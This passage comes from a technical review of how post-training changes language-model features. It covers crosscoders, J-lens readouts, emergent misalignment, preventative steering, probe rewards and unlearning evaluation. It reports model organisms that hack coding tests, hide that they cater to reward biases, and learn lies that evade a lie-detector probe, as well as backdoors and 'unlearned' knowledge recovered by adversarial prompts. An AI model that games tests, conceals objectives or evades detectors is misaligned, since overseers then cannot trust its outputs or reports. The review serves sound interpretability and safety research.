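
An entry whose length is 0.1 in the base model and 0.9 in the post-trained model has R = 0.1. A value near 0.5 indicates that the two models share the feature. A value near 0 suggests that post-training created the feature, and a value near 1 suggests that post-training removed it.

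The penalty can distort this ratio in two ways. Suppose an entry is active with strength 1, and that the best direction for rebuilding the activations would have length 1 in the post-trained model and 0.2 in the base model. With λ = 0.4, a base direction of length ℓ contributes

(0.2 − ℓ)² + 0.4ℓ = 0.04 + ℓ²

to the loss. This is lowest when ℓ is zero, so training removes the base direction and R becomes 0. The feature looks new although the base model had it in a weaker form. This fault is called shrinkage.

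The other fault is decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared feature into two entries, one for each model. If a feature has strength 2 and a direction of length 1 in each model, a single shared entry has a penalty of 2λ(1 + 1) = 4λ. Two separate entries have a penalty of 2λ each, which also totals 4λ, and they rebuild the activations equally well. Because the loss does not favour the shared entry, a feature that never changed can appear as one feature lost and another gained.

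*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this penalty by keeping only the largest strengths in each batch of activations. A split feature then takes up two of a limited number of places, while a shared entry takes up only one, which discourages splitting during training.

Limiting the number of active entries makes a different error more likely, in which the crosscoder misses features that did change. Narrow fine-tuning often affects features that are rarely active. Failing to rebuild a feature that occurs on one token in 10,000, with a squared size of 4, adds only 0.0004 to the average error, while missing one that occurs on one token in 10, with a squared size of 1, adds 0.1. Common features, which both models usually share, therefore take most of the entries.

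The Delta-Crosscoder reserves 80% of its dictionary for differences between the models and adds a term to the loss:

L_Δ = ‖(x_post − x_base) − Σ_{i∈N} f_i (d_i^post − d_i^base)‖²

Here N is the set of reserved entries. Shared entries can't contribute to this sum, so the reserved ones must account for what changed. To make the changes more visible, Kassem and colleagues took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half, and ran both models on all the resulting text.

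The method was tested on ten model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a fault or quirk, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. In every setting, the three reserved entries most specific to the fine-tuned model included features that controlled the trained behaviour when used for steering. One model had picked up a preference from training on sequences of numbers, and one of its strongest entries responded to cats together with structured numbers. The method beat other dictionary-based approaches, but only matched one that averages the activation differences and needs no dictionary.

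*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduces the dedicated-feature crosscoder, designed for models with different architectures. It divides the dictionary into entries for model A only, entries for model B only and shared entries. An entry for model A only has a direction of exactly zero in model B. Standard crosscoders almost never produce an exact zero. In one standard crosscoder from the paper, the 500 entries most specific to each model had average ratios of 0.89 and 0.17.

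On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, the new design found more of those 102 than a standard crosscoder did. It usually also produced more false positives, some of them shared concepts that it wrongly assigned to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because an auditor looking for dangerous differences would rather check a false alarm than miss a real difference. The false positives are a serious drawback for someone asking whether post-training created a feature. The design sets the base model's direction to zero for every entry in the "new" group, so an entry's place there is no evidence that the base model lacked the feature.

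To check whether an entry's feature is exclusive to one model, the researchers train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, use it to translate the entry's direction, and steer each model with its own version. If the two models behave alike, the feature probably isn't exclusive. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, entries from the new design passed this test for exclusivity more often than entries from a standard crosscoder.

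Even this check can mistake an old feature for a new one, because a model may contain a direction without acting on it. Reasoning models, for example, often write "Wait" and go back over a step. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a steering vector for this backtracking from a base model's activations. Adding the vector made the reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model. The base model apparently already represented something relevant to backtracking, and training gave later layers a new use for it. A test that only compared the effects of steering would have classed the direction as new.

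### Reuse at the level of neurons

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model. They could do this directly because neurons do not need to be matched between versions of a model. The fine-tuned models had backdoors, misaligned behaviour from narrow training, or preferences learned from seemingly unrelated data. They found that fine-tuning reused functions that the neurons already had from pre-training. This helped with auditing, because descriptions of the affected neurons could point to a hidden behaviour. Most of the unlearning methods they tested also appeared to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

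These were narrow fine-tunes, but instruction tuning shows a similar pattern. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) studied neurons that become involved in a judgement when researchers disturb other parts of the network. It first found these neurons in instruction-tuned models, then tested the corresponding base models on the same prompts. The same neurons responded there, in the same graded way as the disturbance grew. The main difference was that the model's overall verdict was 3 to 4 times as strong after post-training in the three comparisons with figures (8.4 compared with 2.0, for example). Two neurons that clearly opposed the verdict in one instruction-tuned model did so only weakly in its base model. Because the search began with the instruction-tuned models, it could have missed neurons that only the base models used.

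Reasoning training seems to leave most neurons with the same kinds of function. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) used a language model to sort neurons into classes by what activated them. The classes were about equally common in a base model and its reasoning version, though neurons for specific subjects were slightly more common in the reasoning version. The paper also trained adapters, sparse networks that learn what fine-tuning changed in the MLP blocks. About 8% of the adapters' features were specific to reasoning, a higher share than among the neurons of either model. The paper describes the sorting as an imperfect proxy, and similar totals could hide a few neurons with new functions.

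Gradient descent does not rule out new features. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that a small network can learn a new neuron during fine-tuning, alongside those it learned in pre-training. But a large language model already has features for a huge range of subjects and styles, so it may rarely need a new one to fit post-training data. That would explain why post-training tends to reuse existing features.

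### Addition at three stages of post-training

Post-training on reasoning can also improve a model's answers without clearly changing the information in its activations. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) compared three versions of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter instruction model: after demonstrations, after preference training and after reinforcement learning. The models added numbers of two, four or six digits. In 47 + 38, 7 + 8 makes 15, so a person writes 5 and carries 1. The carry is useful to study because its correct value is always known.

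Dalton trained linear probes for the carries at every layer of the first and last versions. The probes' accuracy was very similar in the two models and stable across layers. To see whether the models used this information, Dalton tried to flip a carry inside the network, which should have changed one digit of the answer and left the rest alone. Steering along the probe directions failed. A method that learns which part of an activation to exchange produced the predicted answer in only 1 of 64 cases after training on demonstrations and 8 of 64 after reinforcement learning. Copying whole activations never worked. The probe results therefore show that the carry information survived post-training, but not that either version calculates with it the way a person would.

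The written reasoning did change. Dalton gave each version the reasoning that another version had written and asked for the final answer. Reasoning from the version trained with reinforcement learning led to higher accuracy whichever version read it, and all three versions did about equally well when given reasoning from the same source. Reinforcement learning had apparently improved the model's written reasoning more than its ability to use written steps.

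In another test, Dalton blocked the model's attention to one step of the reasoning at a time. Steps that applied a carry mattered more after preference training and reinforcement learning than after demonstrations alone. But preference training increased the model's reliance on these steps without a comparable rise in accuracy. Some behavioural differences were small. Writing out the working raised the final version's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, which was not significantly more than the gain for the version trained only on demonstrations.

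### The assistant's reactions while it reads

Post-training can also change when a concept becomes active. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compared a production Claude model with its base model by applying the J-lens to both on the same text. In one prompt, a user reports taking either 1,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, and adds that "all my pain is gone". The researchers read the activation at the word "is", before the user had asked anything.

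| Dose in the prompt | Base model's readout | Post-trained model's readout |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg | pain, now, feels | safely, safe, maximum |
| 8,000 mg | pain, now, feels | unsafe, dangerous, WARNING |

The base model's readout followed the user's sentence, while the post-trained model's contained an assessment the assistant might give in its reply. The researchers saw the same shift in nine prompts that mentioned a bereavement in passing, such as a question about preserving a late relative's letters. Words like "sorry" and "grief" reached the top of both models' readouts during the reply, but in the post-trained model they reached the top during the user's message more often than in the base model.

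Both models represented sympathy when they wrote their replies, so post-training can't have created the concept in these cases, but it seems to have made it active earlier. This may be because a base model has to predict the user's next words, whereas an assistant is trained only on its own words, which leaves the activations at the user's words free for preparing a reply.

The post-trained model's readouts also contained words that looked like comments on its own behaviour. When the model played one of 40 characters, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly at the token that opened its turn. They did not rank highly when the prompt identified the model as Claude, and never did in the base model. In another experiment, the researchers started the model's reply with an option it had earlier rejected, for example in a choice between favouring animal welfare and favouring cheap food.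 "BUT" then appeared strongly in the readout, though in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been given.

The base and post-trained models differed most when told not to think about something. Both had to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They copied it perfectly, but the forbidden concept still reached the top five words of the readout in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" also reached the top five in 93% of trials with the post-trained model, compared with 17% for the base model. For "damn", the figures were 82% and 30%. Neither "damn" nor the "fail" words appeared when the models were told to think about the concept.

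The researchers tentatively interpret this as a sign that the model assesses its own thinking. They have not shown that the failure itself produces the words, and the instruction alone might produce them. The base model's rates are well above zero, so post-training more likely strengthened an existing association than created a new one.

### A reward-hacking model at four checkpoints

The same study followed a model organism as it was trained to hack its reward, which for a coding model means making the tests pass without solving the problem. Its developers first fine-tuned it on synthetic documents that described particular ways of doing this, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. It learned to cheat on many of the tasks and also began to misbehave in broader ways that it had not been trained to. Later safety training made it behave well in chat-like evaluations, but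 it still misbehaved as a coding agent.

The researchers gave four checkpoints the same 40 coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system without mentioning tests, and half showed a test the code had to pass. The researchers counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" appeared among the top ten in the J-lens. The results below are for replies that the researchers had started with the word "I".

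| Checkpoint | Words related to deception |
|---|---|
| Baseline, without the documents or reinforcement learning | Essentially none |
| After the synthetic documents | Already common |
| After reinforcement learning on coding | More common still |
| After safety training | Reduced, but still present |

One prompt was a request for a program to check credit card numbers, with no test to cheat on. The baseline's readout contained "code", "request" and "prompt", while the readouts at the other three checkpoints contained mostly words like "fake" and "secretly". The signal was strongest at the word "I" and weaker in the rest of the reply, and it did not appear on prompts unrelated to coding.

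The documents alone had therefore created the association before the model received any reward for cheating. The model probably already had the concepts of fakery and fraud, which any model trained on web text would need. It seems likely that the documents linked these concepts to the model's role as a coding assistant, and that reinforcement learning strengthened the link. Without an ablation test, these counts don't establish that the concepts caused the cheating.

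A second model organism had learned that the systems scoring its answers had fixed biases, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate. It catered to these biases and concealed this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 in its J-lens readouts even when the prompt was a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared in a version without the hidden objective. The logit lens showed neither word in the two cases where it was tried on the biased model, so relying on it alone would have been misleading.

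### Emergent misalignment and the persona features behind it

Narrow training can change behaviour far outside its subject. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to some unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. When the user in the training examples said the insecure code was for a security class, the broader misbehaviour largely disappeared, although the code was the same.

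*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause. It compared activations before and after the harmful fine-tuning, picked out the entries that had grown most, and steered with them. The most influential entry stood for what the paper called a toxic persona. In ordinary text, this entry was most active on the words of morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original model give misaligned answers, and steering away from it made the misaligned models behave better. The entry's strength also indicated which fine-tuned models would misbehave.

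The feature therefore existed before the harmful fine-tuning, which made it active in situations where it had been inactive. This fits the finding by Moskvoretskii and colleagues that a direction for evil forms very early in pre-training and can still steer the finished assistant. Kassem and colleagues found a similar feature in smaller open models. One of their entries for a misaligned model responded to manipulative persuasion, sexualised role-play and risky investments. This mixture makes more sense as a type of character than as a topic.

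A simple calculation shows why a narrow set of examples might strengthen such a broad feature. Suppose a base model treats 1% of authors as malicious and 99% as careful. Malicious authors write insecure code half the time, and careful ones 1% of the time. After one insecure program, the probability that its author is malicious is

0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34

After a second, it is about 0.96. A model that has to predict thousands of such programs can lower its loss on all of them by moving the assistant towards the malicious character, who also gives bad advice about other things. If the user has asked for insecure code for a class, a careful author would write it too, so the examples are weak evidence about the author's character. Gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but strengthening one existing feature may fit the data more easily than learning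 a separate rule for code.

In OpenAI's experiments, fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to reverse the shift and restore good behaviour. Developers can also try to prevent the shift by intervening on the persona's direction during training.

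## Aiming post-training at a chosen feature

Ordinary post-training changes features only as a by-product of changing the model's outputs. Once researchers have a direction for a feature, such as the toxic persona behind emergent misalignment, they can control the effects of training by adding or removing the direction while the model trains, or by using it to score the model's answers.

### Learning an edit instead of new weights

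Representation fine-tuning keeps every weight in the model fixed and learns a small edit to the activations. *ReFT* (2024) introduced it as an alternative to LoRA, which learns small additions to the weight matrices. Its main version changes an activation h as follows:

h ← h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R contains a few directions of length 1, at right angles to one another, so Rh gives the activation's current strength along each of them. Wh + b gives the target strengths, which depend on the activation. The edit replaces the current strengths with the targets and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

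For example, the activation (3, −1, 2, 0) has strength 2 along the single direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). If the target strength is 5, the edit adds three times the direction and gives (4.5, 0.5, 3.5, 1.5). If another activation is already at its target, the edit leaves it unchanged, whereas a fixed steering vector would add the same amount to both.

The researchers choose some layers and a few positions at the start and end of the prompt. They then run the model with the edit in place and adjust R, W and b to make the correct answers more probable:

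L = −Σ_i log p(y_i | x, y_<i)

Here x is the prompt, y_i is token i of the answer, and p is the edited model's probability. On LLaMA-7B, the edit had 0.031% as many parameters as the model, compared with 0.826% for LoRA. It averaged 80.2% on eight commonsense tests, compared with LoRA's 74.7%, but did worse on arithmetic, with 42.6% to LoRA's 46.9%. The paper suggests that the edit has less influence on long answers because it changes only the prompt's activations.

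These are old models, but the method is still in use. Bao and colleagues treat a version with four directions as a competitive baseline on AxBench. *HEFT* (2025) describes variants that combine several skills or learn from data held in different places.

The method targets a task rather than a named feature. Gradient descent determines the directions, so someone still has to work out what they represent. The edit also has to be applied every time the model runs.

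### Adding an unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering starts from a known direction and needs no edit after training. To keep a model from becoming malicious, the developer steers it towards malice while it trains on harmful data, then stops steering. The method comes from a 2025 paper on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, examined how it works, mainly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

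1. Build a steering vector v for the trait as a difference of means, using the model's own answers written under instructions to show the trait or its opposite.
2. During fine-tuning, add the vector at one layer and every token: h ← h + εv.
3. After fine-tuning, run the model without the vector.

The training data consisted of malicious advice. In one example, a user asks how to help someone become more open to other perspectives, and the assistant recommends gaslighting and isolation. Ordinary fine-tuning on this data gave the model an average evil score of 91.7 out of 100. Preventative steering reduced the score to 63.3 with ε = 1, 33.3 with ε = 2 and 2.8 with ε = 9.

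The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual explanation: the vector already moves the activations in the direction that fits the data, so the weights don't have to. Suppose the model's own weights produce a strength s along v, which starts at 0, and the harmful answers are most probable when the total strength is 2. A simple loss with this property is

L = (s + ε − 2)²

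With ε = 0, training raises s to 2, and the model acquires the trait. With ε = 2, the loss is already zero, so s stays at 0. With ε = 3, the total s + ε is too high, so training lowers s to −1. The developer then removes the vector, and s keeps its trained value.

Grant and colleagues' measurements resemble the case of ε = 3. At the start of ordinary fine-tuning, the gradient pushed activations towards the evil direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.012. Adding the vector with ε = 2 reversed the push, and the average similarity became −0.021. By the end of training, the strength along the direction had risen by 5.7 in the unprotected model and fallen by 7.0 in the protected one. The loss was lowest at ε = 0.75, so the values of ε that protected the model best were higher than the value that fitted the data best.

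This overshoot could explain why preventative steering also weakens a trait that a model already has. When the group further trained a model on the same malicious data it had already learned from, preventative steering left its trait score 61 points lower than ordinary training did. In the same test, inoculation prompting, which trains the model with an instruction to show the trait and then removes the instruction, lowered the score by only 0.7 points.

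To test whether the direction of the gradient matters, the group changed it directly, without adding a vector. When they forced the gradient to push away from evil throughout one pass over the malicious data, the score was 0.5 instead of 90.0. When they forced it towards evil on harmless data, the score was 97.7, but the model's text also became much less coherent. But removing the gradient's component along the evil direction left the score at 89.6. The model can therefore learn the trait in other ways, and the reversed push is only part of the explanation.

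### What preventative steering costs

The vector can also block harmless learning. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters. A selective method would block the malice but still let the model learn to write in capitals. Without the vector, 99.4% of the model's text was in capitals. With ε = 2, the share fell to 50.8%, and values of 3 or more blocked both the malice and most of the capitals.

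Preventative steering has little effect on some traits. For hallucination (making up facts), it lowered the score only from 99.3 to 86.0. It had almost no effect on the smaller Qwen3-4B, where the gradient already pointed away from the hallucination direction without the vector. Developers can measure this gradient before training and use it as an early warning that steering may fail. The check can miss failures, though, because on the larger model the vector shifted the gradient strongly and still gave little protection.

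A vector for one trait can also change other behaviour. Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering in *follow up experiments on preventative steering* because it preserved MMLU scores. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also preserved refusals. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, with vectors of increasing strength. Without a vector, fine-tuning raised trait expression to between 89 and 100%. Attack success in the table is the share of HarmBench's harmful requests that the model complied with.

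| Model | Trait | Trait left at strength 3 | Attack success, no vector | Attack success, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

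The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than hallucination. This made the models safer, perhaps because the hallucination data had weakened their refusals and the vector counteracted this. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. On the 14-billion-parameter model, it left attack success unchanged but raised compliance with unsafe requests on another test, XSTest, from 42% to 59%. MMLU scores varied by no more than 2.1 points as the strength changed, so a developer who checked only general knowledge would have missed these changes. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

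### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (2025) withholds the unwanted concept from the model instead of supplying it. The researchers choose a set of directions d_i for the concept, at right angles to one another, and ablate them all throughout fine-tuning:

h ← h − Σ_i (h · d_i) d_i

Later layers then receive nothing along these directions, so the model has to fit the data without them. The method applies the same projection to the gradients, which removes their components along these directions. After training, the model runs without the projection.

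In Grant and colleagues' experiment, deleting the gradient alone barely reduced the evil trait, which suggests that concept ablation's effect comes mostly from projecting the activations. But the experiment used only one direction and one trait, and concept ablation can remove several directions.

A fair test has to include something the model should learn, because a method that blocks all learning would also block the unwanted trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore used training data with two traits. In one case, the data was reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without picking up the broad misalignment that such advice can cause.

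Over nine setups of this kind, concept ablation and KL regularisation (a penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities) balanced the two traits less well, on average, than preventative steering or inoculation prompting. In three setups where a prompt could not reliably bring out the unwanted trait, concept ablation did slightly better than inoculation prompting, and preventative steering worked well in two of the three.

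The group's own method, the inoculation adapter, uses a small set of added weights instead of a vector. They first train these weights to produce the unwanted trait, then freeze them. Next they train a second set on the real data with the first set attached, then delete the first set. This can stop the model from learning an ability it does not yet have, even when no prompt or steering vector could reliably bring that ability out. In one test, every training answer was in French, encoded with a letter-shifting cipher. The model did not reliably learn the cipher, but it did learn to speak some French, although this training contained no unencoded French words.

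The basic adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits, but the model also learned less of the wanted ones than it did with preventative steering. Riché and colleagues caution that their confidence intervals are too wide to show how much better the adapters are. The ranking of the methods also varied considerably between setups, so a developer would have to compare them on their own data.

### Training what the model would say if interrupted

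Counterfactual reflection training targets a group of concepts without adding or removing any direction. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that if a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it reasons there, even when nobody asks it to comment.

The procedure in *Verbalizable Representations* starts with 10,000 tasks from the environments Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning. Claude Haiku 4.5 started each task, and the researchers cut it off at a randomly chosen turn. In some cases the model had already done something wrong, in others it was in a position to, and the rest were random. The researchers then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"

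To produce the answers, they gave the same model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution and had it write two to four paragraphs applying the relevant ones to the task. In one task, the model had silenced a failing test by making a form's save function do nothing but return "False", and the reflection called this deceptive. The researchers removed the principles from the finished examples and trained the model only on the reflections:

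L = −Σ_(i in reflection) log p(y_i | task so far, question, y_<i)

This loss can change how the model handles the task, even though it does not reward a better next step. The tokens of the reflection attend to activations from earlier positions, so the model can predict the reflection better by representing ideas such as honesty at those positions, before the question appears. When no question follows, the same activations can influence what the model does next.

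The dishonesty score on the fabricated-bug test fell from 0.25 to 0.07 mainly because reports that had only hinted at the fabrication now admitted it outright. Ablating the J-lens vectors for 176 words about ethics and reflection brought the score back to 0.22, which undid this share of the gain:

(0.22 − 0.07) / (0.25 − 0.07) = 0.15 / 0.18 ≈ 83%

Ablation did not change the untrained model's score, so it does not make every model less honest. On the role-play test, ablation closed only about 24% of the gap between the two models.

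The 83% indicates how far the gain on the first test depended on the removed directions, but it doesn't prove that the model was reasoning about ethics in the way the words suggest. The researchers picked words whose vectors had become more active on the test prompts, and the 176 overlapping directions could also carry other information. A useful control would remove the same number of directions whose activity rose as much in training but which stand for unrelated words. The test was also small, and it doesn't show whether reflections work better than training directly on honest reports.

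### Using a feature as a reward

A developer can also leave the activations alone and use a feature to decide which answers training reinforces. *Anatomy of Post-Training*, by Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), sets out the theory. Suppose training maximises a reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x, minus a KL penalty of strength β. The best possible trained model then gives each answer a probability proportional to

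π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π₀ is the model before training. If the reward partly reflects an unwanted concept, such as flattery, the developer can subtract a score s for it, read from a probe, a steering direction or a sparse autoencoder:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y)

Suppose two answers start out equally likely, β is 1, and the flattering answer has a reward of 2 while the plain one has a reward of 1. After training, the flattering answer is e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely as the plain one. Now suppose the flattering answer has a flattery score of 1, the plain one has a score of 0, and λ is 1. Subtracting λ times the score from each reward gives both answers a corrected reward of 1, so they stay equally likely. Adding that term instead would strengthen the concept.

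Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of the post-training data for Llama 3.1 8B. Correcting the reward, steering during training and inoculation prompting all greatly reduced the traits. Deleting the tokens that expressed a trait worked less reliably when the trait was spread throughout an answer.

Probes can also supply the main reward when checking an answer takes a lot of resources. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used them to reduce hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B. Gemini 2.5 Pro first used web search to label the claims in Gemma's long answers as supported or not, and the researchers trained two probes on these labels. One finds factual claims and the other estimates whether a claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to keep, retract or correct it.

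Two more probes estimate whether a retraction or correction has fixed the problem. Their score, multiplied by ratings for readability and relevance, is the reward for reinforcement learning. All the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training can't raise its reward by rearranging its activations. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while using Gemini to compute them would have cost about $344,000.

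The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from the model writing the rest of its answer more carefully after retractions and corrections were inserted partway through, and 13 came from the errors that these insertions fixed. The original model, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, had roughly 31% fewer hallucinations. Running probes alongside the model therefore accounts for much of the benefit, and the change in its weights accounts for a smaller part.

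The trained model's answers contained 63.4 factual claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not improve by making fewer claims. Most benchmark scores barely changed, though MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the model could have learned some of Gemini's mistakes. Prasad and colleagues also checked labels by hand.

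### When the model learns to satisfy the detector

A probe imperfectly measures the property that the developer wants. A model rewarded for scoring well on the probe can learn either the property or answers that the probe misjudges. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied which of these happens.

Researchers built 65,000 examples in which a model has background information and a user asks about it. Each example has a truthful answer and one that contradicts the background. They trained a linear probe on 5% of the examples to detect the false answers, then used it to label the rest. A truthful answer earned a reward of 1, a lie the probe detected earned −1, and a lie it missed earned 2. The high reward for missed lies represents human raters who prefer a pleasing falsehood when they don't notice that it's false.

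If the probe caught a share p of lies at random, the average reward for lying would be

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

This exceeds the reward for honesty only when p is below one third. Yet models trained by reinforcement learning lied in more than 85% of their answers even when the probe caught around 70% of the lies in the original data. The models had learned to give false answers that the probe usually missed. The probe read a frozen model's activations here too, so freezing the model that the probe reads does not prevent evasion.

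Three choices made honesty more likely:

- **A more accurate detector.** With a probe that caught 95% of lies, 8% of the trained model's answers were false. With one that caught 57%, the figure was 93%.
- **Training on fixed answers.** Preference training on existing pairs of answers kept lying below 25% at realistic levels of accuracy. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out its own answers, so it has more chance to find the detector's gaps.
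- **A stronger KL penalty.** When the probe caught about 70% of lies, raising the penalty for moving away from an honest starting model brought lying close to zero. With a very weak penalty, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. The penalty mattered much less when the probe caught about 90%.

Prasad and colleagues saw no sign of evasion over their 360 training steps. They suggest that the model found it easier to learn to fix errors than to fool the probes, and acknowledge that longer training might change this.

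Lies that evade a probe may still be detectable. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, many of the lies the probe missed scored higher than honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them, but with more false alarms. They recommend keeping a separate detector out of training to check for evasion.

The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, and the effects in much larger models are unclear. Detectors tend to become more accurate as models grow, but a more capable model might also need fewer examples to learn which lies go unpunished. Developers of reasoning models have also been weakening the KL penalty, which would remove one of the protections.

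## Checking what a change really did

A model that has learned to evade one probe will pass any test based on that probe. To judge a claim that training has added, strengthened or removed a feature, researchers therefore need several kinds of evidence. Six checks cover most of the ways to be wrong, and the last two come last because they require more training:

1. Does the behaviour change on new kinds of prompt?
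2. Has the feature's strength in the hidden layers changed?
3. Does ablating the feature reverse the change in behaviour?
4. Have other abilities suffered?
5. Does the change survive further training?
6. Does it happen again with other random seeds?

Machine unlearning shows why all six matter. It means training a finished model to behave as if it had never seen certain data, such as private records or hazardous material, while keeping its other abilities. A model that has stopped giving the answers but still holds the knowledge can look just like one that has lost it.

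### The matched control

Any training changes a model somewhat, so comparing it with the original can mislead. A matched control goes through the same training, with the same prompts and number of steps, but without the ingredient under test. For example, refusal words ranked high in one readout from Petrowitsch and colleagues. This looked like a sign of a backdoor, but a matched control showed that the backdoor was not the reason.

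The ideal control for unlearning is a model that was never trained on the data. Training one is rarely practical for a large model, so the benchmark TOFU uses invented authors. It trains one model on information about all of them and a second, the gold model, on information about all except those the first must later unlearn. After perfect unlearning, the first model would be indistinguishable from the gold model.

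A team that promotes a new training method also needs to compare it with improving the training data. Google DeepMind's interpretability team points out that better data is an extremely strong competitor to any method that uses a model's internals.

### Behaviour on new kinds of prompt

A change fails this check if the old behaviour returns when the wording or format is different. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) describes models that passed standard tests of forgetting but gave different results when researchers changed the questions. The Taiwanese news report *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成* (何, 2026) gives the figures. Adversarial prompts drew out the target information in 72.8 to 84.3% of attempts on models fine-tuned to forget it, compared with 87.5% for a model with no unlearning. Prompts in seven other languages succeeded in only 33 of 1,116 attempts, but this low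 rate would be evidence of forgetting only if the original model answered the same questions in those languages.

The answer format can mislead too. WMDP-cyber has 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, which models usually answer with a letter. Some unlearned models score close to 25%, the rate for guessing. Shone and Dunlap tested public models trained by various methods to forget this material, and compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press account, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. A model without the facts would rank the right answer first on roughly a quarter of those questions, or somewhat more if the wrong answers were easy to rule out.

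### Strength in the hidden layers

The next check is to measure the feature on prompts where it should be active. A claim that the change strengthened the feature fails if the feature is no stronger than in the control, and a claim that the change removed it fails if the feature is still stronger than in a model that never had it.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, ran this check on 398 public models that eight methods had trained to forget some of TOFU's authors. They asked questions that implied an author without giving the name, and kept only those on which the model did not produce the name. They then counted how often part of the name appeared among the top ten words of the J-lens in the middle-to-late layers. If A is that share, the score is

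score = (A_unlearned − A_gold) / (A_original − A_gold)

Suppose the name appears on 60% of questions for the original model, 20% for the gold model and 48% for the unlearned one. The score is (48 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.7, so unlearning has closed only 30% of the gap between the original model and one that never learned about the author. The table gives results for five of the methods.

| Method | What the training does | Models above the gold model | Median score |
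|---|---|---|---|
| IdkNLL | Teaches the model to say it doesn't know | 100% | 1.00 |
| RMU | Disturbs intermediate activations on the material to forget | 83% | 0.88 |
| GradDiff | Raises the loss on the material to forget | 85% | 0.62 |
| SimNPO | Treats the old answers as ones to reject | 98% | 0.62 |
| NPO | Treats the old answers as ones to reject | 46% | 0.00 |

Across all eight methods, 85% of the models scored above the gold model, 73% significantly so. NPO looks much better than the rest here, but in Microsoft's study every fine-tuning method, including NPO, leaked in more than 70% of attempts. The two studies used different models, so their results do not contradict each other. A low score on one readout doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, especially as the J-lens can miss information that a model uses without naming.

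Shone and Dunlap's internal evidence also suggests that most of the methods they tested hide knowledge. In some models, text about cybersecurity disrupted the computation, much as a trigger switches on a backdoor. In others, the right answer seemed to rank first partway through the network and lose that rank only near the output. As *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) notes, methods that edit specific features typically assume that the information sits in a few identifiable directions or neurons, so they may leave it intact elsewhere.

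### When to refit a probe

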